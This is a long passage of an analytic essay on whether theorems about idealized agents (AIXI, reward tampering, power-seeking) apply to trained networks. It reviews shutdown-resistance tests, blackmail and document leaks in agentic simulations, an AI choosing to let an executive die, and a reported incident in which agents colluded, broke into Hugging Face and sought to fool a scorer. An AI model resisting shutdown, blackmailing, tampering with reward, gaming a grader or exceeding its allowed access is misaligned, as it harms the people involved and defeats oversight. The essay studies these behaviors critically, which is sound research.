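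The bound also doesn't restrict when errors occur, so a predictor with a nearly perfect record can still be badly wrong at a step that matters. Suppose a process outputs 0 until some step near the millionth and 1 from then on. Specifying a typical step of that size takes about 20 bits, so this process is only slightly more complex than one that outputs 0 forever. When the change comes, the predictor is almost certain of another 0, so its squared error is close to 1. This is well within the bound, which allows a total squared error of about 7 for 20 bits of complexity.

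### From prediction to action

In AIXI, each program $q$ stands for an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program that doesn't reproduce its history so far and picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V_q^{\pi},$$

where $V_q^{\pi}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ would earn in environment $q$ up to some horizon. It takes the first action, sees what happens and calculates again.

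Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the first has 80 percent of the weight. One plan earns a reward of 5 in the first environment and nothing in the second, for a weighted average of 4. Another earns 3 in the first and 10 in the second, for a weighted average of 4.4. AIXI chooses the second plan, although the first plan earns more in the environment with more weight.

AIXI is uncomputable because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce the required output. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps. It needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per action. A useful model of the world would take far more than 100 bits, but even at $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Ngo had this sort of exhaustive search in mind when he said that AIXI models a different phenomenon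 from intelligence.

In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other agent could learn significantly faster across all tasks. He thought the choice of universal machine mattered only slightly, but in 2015 he helped show that it matters a great deal.

### The choice of machine

The same task takes programs of different lengths on different universal machines, just as it takes a different number of characters in different programming languages. But a program for one machine will run on another if you put a translator in front of it, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator. This adds only a constant to the bound on prediction error.

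Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they consider an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of programs as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They construct a universal machine that gives this environment half of the total weight and scales everything else down by a factor of $\varepsilon/2$. They call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

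Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards range from 0 to 1. While the agent obeys, both environments produce the same observations, so it never sees evidence against the threat. It stays 99 percent sure that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward. Disobeying is therefore worth at most 0.0099, and the agent will keep doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01. The same change barely affects prediction. It divides the weight of every ordinary program by 200, a penalty of less than 8 bits, which raises the upper bound on total squared error by less than 3.

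In one example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well again, because possible punishment in the distant future doesn't affect its choices.

These priors undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the top score if it measures simplicity with the same machine as the test, but with another machine it can score close to the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that *every* policy is Pareto optimal, because for any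 policy, some environment gives it high reward and its rivals low reward. Shah similarly chose a utility function to fit the twitching robot's behavior.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no successful definition of a natural machine. One suggestion is to require short translators to and from some reference machine. The dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon=0.01$ would probably pass that test if its policy is simple. One translator is about 7 bits long, and the length of the other depends largely on how many bits it takes to describe the policy and the reference machine. The requirement also leaves the choice of reference machine open.

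A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter point to an algorithm whose average reward over time approaches the best possible, whatever the machine. But it has to take actions it knows are likely to be extremely harmful, and it could meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats added exploration as the main way to ease the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all.

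AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. For a trained network, the closest thing to the choice of universal Turing machine is the combined effect of its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Nobody knows how to express that effect as a prior over environments, so for now, if a theorem holds for some priors and fails for others, we can't use it to determine which case the network is in.

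### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, use an idealized agent to argue that advanced agents could interfere with how their reward is provided. Their agent has to infer its goal from the rewards it observes. They argue that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is meant to represent.

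Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse. Each day a supervisor types a score for the plants' health into a computer, and the agent receives the score as its reward. All the data so far fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the plants and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in the computer. The agent can test them by changing the number itself. If it enters a perfect score while the plants are wilting, the first hypothesis predicts a low reward and the second a high one. The reward will be high, and no observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives comes through the computer.

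Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much time the agent has left and how likely it thinks the second hypothesis is. Suppose daily rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent averages 0.7, it has 1,000 days left, and it gives the second hypothesis a 1 percent chance. By testing, the agent loses at most one day's reward. If the second hypothesis is right, it can then earn 0.3 more a day, or about 300 over the rest of its life. At a 1 percent chance, the expected gain is about 3. With only 100 days left, the expected gain is 0.3 and the test isn't worth the risk. The expected gain is also 0.3 if the agent has 1,000 days left but gives the second hypothesis only a 0.1 percent chance.

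The whole argument, including the claim that people couldn't stop such an agent, needs six assumptions:

| Assumption | Could a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can think of both hypotheses | Yes. Language models have read about reward hacking, and o3 often reasoned about its grader. |
| It treats rewards as evidence about its goal and plans to maximize them over time | Doubtful. Training uses rewards to change a network's parameters, and in use it usually receives none. |
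| It has no strong initial bias toward the intended hypothesis | Unknown. It depends on which goals training favors. |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Sometimes. It depends on oversight and on how far ahead the agent plans. |
| Its actions are varied enough to reach the source of reward | Yes for a system with internet access and programming tools, no for one that only plays a board game. |
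| It can beat the people who try to stop it | Yes at Go, but that is weak evidence about people who control its hardware. |

Towards AI's summary, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, discusses the last two of the paper's six assumptions and says that beating such an agent would be no easier than beating AlphaGo. Several of the assumptions are only claims that something is likely, so the result is closer to an informal argument than to a theorem. Cohen and Hutter nevertheless wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time, which is still alarming but too low to justify "probably".

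The main published criticism concerns the second assumption. Turner argued in the same year that reward shapes a network without becoming its aim, and the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* takes up his question of whether models "get" reward at all. Turner is right about the form of the argument, because training doesn't require a network to work out what its rewards mean. But a network could come to behave like the agent in the argument without working that out. The late o3 snapshot usually sided with its grader, and it acquired that tendency during training, not by testing hypotheses about its goal. Such evidence supports the worry about tampering but not this particular argument for it.

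Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and quantilizers, though they have concerns about all of them. The greenhouse numbers show why planning only a short way ahead would help.

### Bringing in limits on computation

A reasoner using Solomonoff induction can be uncertain about how a coin will land, but never about the output of a program it could run. Real reasoners are constantly uncertain about such outputs. For example, nobody knows the $10^{100}$th digit of π, even though finding it requires no new data from the world.

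*Logical Induction*, by a group at MIRI, proposes a standard for reasoning well about mathematical statements before proving them. The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the standard using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits against it.

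This condition implies, among other things, that prices must converge. If the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, and the profits would grow without limit. *Logical Induction* (2016) makes this argument rigorous, with extra steps because its traders' strategies must vary continuously with prices. Logical inductors also come to assign high probabilities to many theorems long before anyone could finish proving them.

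The logical induction algorithm is computable, which is an advance on AIXI. But the logical induction criterion forbids only *unlimited* profits, so a trader may still take any finite amount from the reasoner. If you replaced the prices on the first billion days with random numbers, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it performs universal induction "given enough time to think", but the criterion doesn't specify how much time is enough. A trained network always acts at some finite time, so even if it met the criterion exactly, the guarantee wouldn't constrain what it does.

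### Training networks on random programs

A better case for a link between Solomonoff induction and real networks begins with how language models learn to predict text. In pretraining, the loss for each symbol is $-\log_2$ of the probability the network gave it. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source picked at random according to some weights. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is then the weighted mixture of all the sources, with the weights updated on the symbols seen so far. A network that reached this minimum would be a Bayesian reasoner without having been programmed as one.

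If the sources are random programs, the mixture is a version of Solomonoff's mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran such programs on universal machines, with limits on program length and running time, and trained networks to predict the output. They report that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. A 2026 review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, places this work in a wider theory in which learning to predict is learning to compress.

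Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their ideal is a mixture over sources of text instead. They could still share Solomonoff's preference for short programs, and some evidence suggests that training favors simplicity. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, researchers trained small networks with two-valued parameters on images of handwritten digits and compared the estimated complexity of the parameters with the training loss. They present the results as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression.

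A system can prefer simple patterns without weighting programs by length. A standard file compressor shortens repetitive text but can do little to shorten the digits of π, which look random even though a short program generates them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction by a neural network likewise doesn't show that its probabilities match those of Solomonoff's mixture.

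Tests on unfamiliar data are more informative, since a universal predictor should adapt to any kind of pattern. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio and mixtures of these. The networks compressed familiar kinds of data well but generally transferred poorly to new kinds, though the paper notes that large foundation models transfer better. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) instead tries to approximate the ideal compressor on a set of visual puzzles, using a network with no earlier training.

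### A small average error and a large particular one

Suppose a network did come very close to the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the original guarantee it would keep. They measure its distance from the ideal by $\eta$, its extra loss in bits over a whole sequence. On average over all the environments in the mixture, the extra squared error is at most $\eta\ln2$. In a single environment $\mu$ with complexity $K(\mu)$, the total error can be as large as the order of

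$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}.$$

The proof that the second term can't be removed changes the predictor only after an unlikely opening. Suppose a sequence's opening has a probability of one in a billion under the mixture, and the predictor is changed to give even odds for the next million bits after that opening. This adds at most a million bits of loss one time in a billion, or 0.001 bits on average, so no test on typical data would detect it. But in the environment that produces this sequence, the predictor is now useless for a million steps, and its total squared error rises by 500,000 (counting the errors for both 0 and 1). If that environment has about a billionth of the total weight, the exact mixture's total would have been at most about 21.

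A network can approximate Solomonoff's predictor on some data without his theorem applying to it. The theorem holds for every computable environment separately, while a small average loss supports only a result about the average. That result guarantees little about the network's behavior in a rare situation, such as its first real chance to escape oversight.

Developers can partly fix this if they know which situations matter. Li and Teng show that when a family of tasks makes up a fixed share of the training data, the guarantee for that family depends on the share, not on how rare the tasks were originally. With a share of 1 percent and $\eta$ still at 0.001, the average extra error on those tasks is at most about 6. This doesn't help with situations that developers didn't think to include.

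Approximation also makes the choice of machine matter more. For exact prediction, switching to a machine whose translators take $c$ bits adds a constant to the bound. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's average bound multiplies $\eta$ by up to $4^c$, which is about a million when $c$ is 10.

The situation is worse on endless sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Part of the reason is that, for any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always outputs the bit the predictor rates less likely. The predictor will never do better than guessing on that program's output, while Solomonoff induction would eventually predict it well. Li and Teng's own bound implies that no computable predictor can keep $\eta$ finite on endless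 sequences. For a real network, their results apply only to sequences of a fixed length, and they leave open how to extend their results on limited training data to longer sequences.

Li and Teng replace the assumption of exact optimality, which no network meets, with the assumption of a small average loss $\eta$, which researchers can partly test. Researchers can estimate $\eta$ on synthetic data, where they know the sources, but they can't calculate it for human text because nobody knows the ideal mixture. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them.

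All of these results concern prediction, but AIXI also searches through plans for the one with the most reward. Pretraining doesn't train a network to do this. Even a language model that matched the ideal mixture exactly would only predict what people write about seizing a reward button. A theorem about AIXI's choices wouldn't apply to it without separate evidence that later training had taught it to plan.

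## What trained agents do when offered power or threatened with shutdown

Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Clark quotes the passage as a summary of his own argument. For years nobody could test such predictions on trained networks, because the networks could do little outside a game. Language models can now send emails, run programs and work on a task for hours, so researchers can put them in situations where gaining power or avoiding shutdown would help with the task, and count how often they try to do either.

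The power-seeking theorems concern the share of goals that favor keeping options open. Clark describes this as a tendency across the space of goals, not a fact about any fixed agent. The theorems don't supply a number for these experiments because, in most of them, researchers write one known goal into the model's instructions, so there is no range of goals over which to calculate a share.

According to the informal argument behind the theorems, an agent has an instrumental reason to resist shutdown if it has an unfinished goal, shutdown would make success less likely, it can act against the shutdown, and it cares about nothing else that outweighs resisting. These conditions can be tested. If the argument explains a model's resistance, the resistance should stop when any of them fails.

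### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarizes the 2026 version of the experiment, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

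When the instructions told the models to comply with a shutdown request, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2 percent of the time when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad, who wrote the summary, isn't surprised by the high initial rates of resistance, since Palisade had told the models to finish a task and hadn't indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the problem lies largely with one of the thirteen models. That is true of the runs in which the models were told to comply with shutdown, but without that instruction, the three most capable models nearly always resisted.

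Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models couldn't tell which instruction took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warned in advance and told to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority, and how to do so | 100% |
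| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the request comes after the test | 100% |

DeepMind's measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model that first tried to submit its answers or looked around the file system counted as not complying, so 7 percent compliance doesn't mean 93 percent sabotage. The conditions in the last three rows also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's environment, so compliance depends heavily on phrasing.

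The last two rows are the most useful for choosing between explanations. None of the models resisted a wipe, or a shutdown after the test. You would expect some of them to resist if they valued survival for its own sake or were imitating stories about machines that fear death. They might still have had a mild wish to survive that a clear instruction outweighed. Some of the original resistance may also have been a kind of play. In a third of the runs where Gemini got no warning and didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

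The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a survival drive. Some defenders of instrumental convergence accept the data but reject the contrast, because Bostrom's thesis requires only a goal that survival serves, not a survival drive. A model that dodges shutdown to finish its maths problems has such a goal. On their view, a clear instruction outweighs the model's reason to avoid shutdown but doesn't remove it, and developers can't anticipate and forbid every harmful way of pursuing every goal.

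The defenders describe the thesis correctly. But if the goal comes from the instructions, you can read it there and don't need a theorem about what most goals would favor. It also matters for safety whether a model picks up its goals from each prompt or carries a goal from one session to the next. If the goals come from the prompt, the same prompt can set limits on what the model may do. The maths test provides little evidence about goals that persist between sessions, because a prompt supplied the task in every run.

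### Blackmail and leaked documents

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tried to separate two possible motives, avoiding replacement and pursuing an assigned goal. The researchers had 16 models from several developers play an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In another, someone claiming to represent a rival company asked for confidential documents. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each model 100 times per condition.

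| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. So the models weren't just using whatever compromising material they found.

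When the models faced only replacement, the emails said that the new system had the same priorities and performed better. An agent that cares about its assignment has no reason to stop a successor that will do the same job better, and GPT-4.1 didn't try to, as the instrumental explanation predicts. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 86 percent of the time, which is harder to explain as a means to the company's goals. Some models wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, and others doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. The high rate is therefore weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it appears, because it comes from the condition where the theory gives the least reason to expect blackmail.

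The leaks aren't a good test of power-seeking either. The researchers made clear that the model was safe from replacement and would gain no influence in its company by leaking. Leaking could only serve the model's assigned goal directly, by helping a company that shared that goal.

Another experiment is closer to the theorems because it varied the goal. It gave Claude Opus 4 one of eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and gave the fictional board the opposite goal. The model leaked documents under all eight. It did so 57 percent of the time when its goal was to promote American interests and 60 percent when it was to share benefits globally, so swapping these two made little difference. But the rate was 84 percent for individual autonomy and 18 percent for collective welfare. Turner and Tadepalli's argument treats swapped goals alike provided that the agent's decision procedure doesn't inherently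 favor some goals over others, and this model's evidently did.

Unclear instructions explain less of the behavior here than in the maths test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, and a ban on disclosing confidential information reduced the leak rate only from 96 to 75 percent. However, they didn't tell the model that these rules took priority over its assigned goal, which was the instruction that changed the results at DeepMind.

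Role-play remains a serious rival explanation. The researchers adjusted the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, blocked harmless alternatives, and placed the information about the affair right next to the threat. They acknowledge that a model might treat the affair as a plot device it is expected to use. In an even more contrived version, models could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Seven of the ten models reported did so more than half the time.

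To check whether the models thought the scenario was a test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider the question before acting. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was an evaluation. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognized the scenario as harmless fiction. But the comparison relies on the model's own classification, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both that classification and its decision to blackmail. The model could also have been playing a role when it said the scenario was real.

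### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Many people expect reinforcement learning to strengthen instrumental behavior, since it rewards whatever gets results. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its later training. That training used example answers first, then comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding.

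Sixteen language-model snapshots responded to the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar behavior. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged each response.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% (19 of 76) |
| After comparisons | 38.2% (29) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% (35) |
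| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% (17) |
| Final model | 11.8% (9) |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise under reinforcement learning followed by a fall. The evidence for the fall is stronger. Compared with the first snapshot, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and 3 changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. The paper's abstract and text give slightly different significance levels, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

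The early rise is doubtful. Most of it had already happened before reinforcement learning began, and the snapshots up to step 450 stayed between 34 and 41 percent except for a peak at step 200. At that step, GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55 percent of the responses, little more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The limit on response length may also explain the fall. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (fragments of text). If later snapshots reason for longer, as often happens in this kind of training, more of their responses may have been cut off before proposing anything. Comparing response lengths would settle this. The researchers also tried to rule out harmful-sounding prompts as the cause of the trend. They removed the pattern in the scores that best distinguished such prompts from the others, and all 16 averages stayed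 the same to three decimal places. But the averages stay the same automatically if the scores are centered on them first, so this check may not have been able to detect an effect of harmful-sounding prompts.

Even if the fall were perfectly reliable, it wouldn't contradict the power-seeking theorems. The theorems compare many reward functions, while this model went through one course of training, on problems where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown earned no reward. The benchmark also records only what a model writes, and some of its prompts come close to asking for the behavior. One asks how an AI system would handle skeptics at a climate conference, including any steps people might not notice. The result does count against the simpler claim that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental behavior.

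### Testing a theorem on small networks

Testing a theorem directly requires many agents with different rewards, which is only practical in small environments. POWERplay, a 2022 toolkit from Gladstone AI, measures power-seeking incentives in simple grid worlds, including some with several agents. Measuring how much power each position offers helps prepare for a test, but the test must also check whether trained networks move to the positions that offer more.

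To run the test on the eight-state example from the 2021 paper, an experimenter could train a batch of small networks on each of the 28 ways to put a reward of 1 in two of the states, then check whether they go right more often than left, as optimal policies do. In three of these cases, left and right are equally good. If the networks always went left in those cases, their bias would come from training rather than from the rewards.

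Networks would probably solve such a small problem, so success would mostly confirm that the training worked. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives a prediction that could more easily fail, because it concerns a situation the agent never met in training. With nine suitable alternatives to shutdown, at least 90 percent of the goals that fit the training data favor avoiding shutdown. If networks trained on varied rewards then accepted shutdown half the time, that would be evidence against the assumption that training picks at random among those goals.

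### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the most detailed real case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how OpenAI's agents came in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can break into software through a specified weakness. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

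OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken in the specified way. They worked out how to produce the secret codes that prove success, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject codes obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

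This incident is much closer to Omohundro's robot than a blackmail scenario is. The agents broke into other machines, used stolen credentials and gained administrator access to a system inside OpenAI, all to get a test score. Agents with many different tasks also settled on the same means. But they all also aimed to pass a scorer, so the incident doesn't show that agents with very different final goals converge on the same means.

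Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, and some crashed or ended their runs while supplying information to the others. In many cases recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, so these agents had little to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned helping their peers, and one OpenAI researcher noted that their training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents.

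The task said that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents knew the attack was out of scope, so unclear instructions are an unlikely explanation, though the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Habits from training are a more plausible explanation. A model that has often earned reward by persisting with hard problems might keep trying when a problem is impossible. METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from the report.

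More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum copy of METR's report, quotes an agent that stayed out after reasoning that another agent's uploads were malicious. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the records, and warned that the model's summaries may have been too charitable. The count of participants is probably more reliable than any account of their motives.

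### Telling the explanations apart

Seeing an agent seek power supports the theorem's explanation only if rival explanations make that behavior less likely. Useful experiments are therefore those where the explanations predict different behavior. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that training gave a model a lasting goal, drawn from a set in which most goals favor survival, and that the model plans for it. If this explanation and its rivals all make blackmail 90 percent likely in a certain scenario, observing blackmail leaves your estimate at 30 percent. If the rivals made blackmail only 10 percent likely, the same observation would raise your estimate to 79 percent.

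In one such experiment, a model could verify that its shutdown would help the task because a better system would take over its saved work and finish more reliably. A model that reasons about means and ends should then accept shutdown, while one that values survival, or has learned never to stop, should resist. Anthropic's replacement-only condition was a rough version of this, but the models' only evidence about the replacement was an email.

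Researchers could test for role-play by keeping the incentives and changing the story. If blackmail depends on the affair, the deadline and the villainous executive, a dull scenario with the same incentives should produce much less of it. Imitation is hardest to rule out when human writing already contains many examples of the behavior. In a stronger test, researchers would train models to pursue goals that nobody has written stories about, and leave those goals out of the prompt. If the models still resisted shutdown more when it would interfere more with their goals, imitation would be a poor explanation.

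Training history could also help distinguish a learned habit from planning toward a goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehavior. If agents earned reward in those runs by working around restrictions, and copies trained without those runs didn't work around them, a learned habit would explain much of the behavior. If the behavior also appeared where training had never rewarded anything like it, planning would be a more plausible explanation.

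Good behavior in current models is also hard to interpret. If the argument about absolute power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is right, an agent that doesn't seek power because it would fail might seek it once it could succeed. But today's models are well able to dodge a shutdown command, so their compliance is some evidence about their current goals.

Anyone who makes a claim about more capable agents should still specify what evidence would count against it. Researchers could train the same lasting goals into a series of increasingly capable models and give each a workable way to avoid shutdown, without instructions on whether to use it. If the more capable models planned better for their goals and could tell that shutdown would prevent those goals from being achieved, but resisted shutdown no more often than the less capable models, that would be evidence against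 the theorem's explanation.

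## How a modelling assumption can be justified

The shutdown and blackmail experiments test the conclusion of a transfer argument, not its modelling assumptions. Researchers can get evidence about the step from idealized agent to network in four ways. They can look for the assumed feature inside a network, replace it with testable behavior, check whether the conclusion still holds when they change the idealization, or derive a new prediction and test it.

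### Looking for plans inside a network

Power-seeking arguments assume an agent that chooses actions for their later consequences. The clearest evidence that training can produce such an agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game without a built-in model of the rules.

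They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their results, and acts on them. To find such plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans improved, as you would expect if it was searching for a solution.

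A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's pattern for the long route to the network's activity. This table gives the share of levels in which the agent then took the long route, with the share for random patterns in brackets:

| Plan changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
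|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| Where it pushes a box | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Of its 96 internal channels, 59 hold planned moves, with separate channels for different directions. Clearing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 58 percent, compared with 11 percent for the other 37. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and erases the end of a path that runs into a wall. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found similar channels and weights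 in four other networks.

So at least one kind of network can learn to plan without anyone building planning in. Sokoban is a favorable case because these networks process the board square by square, which makes a plan easy to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The results for language models are more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They point out that a probe could predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the program plans nothing. One of their tests is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent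 the word "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently, and suppressing the internal features for the planned word made them worse at it. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can be misleading on its own. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the end of a couplet's first line could identify the rhyme that the model would use in the second. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept using information from the rhyming word itself.

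The power-seeking theorem assumes a goal that ranks every outcome the agent could bring about. A plan to reach a rhyme or a target square doesn't do this, and is easier to find. An agent with a mistaken map may miss its goal while still pursuing it, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes the internal map of a grid world in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and judges the model's moves against that map. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because behavioral measures depend on how researchers define a goal, and internal measures depend on how they interpret internal states. This is a reasonable worry about the word "goal", but it applies less to interventions, because researchers can check whether added activity sends a box along the longer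 route whatever they call that activity.

### A world model from competence alone

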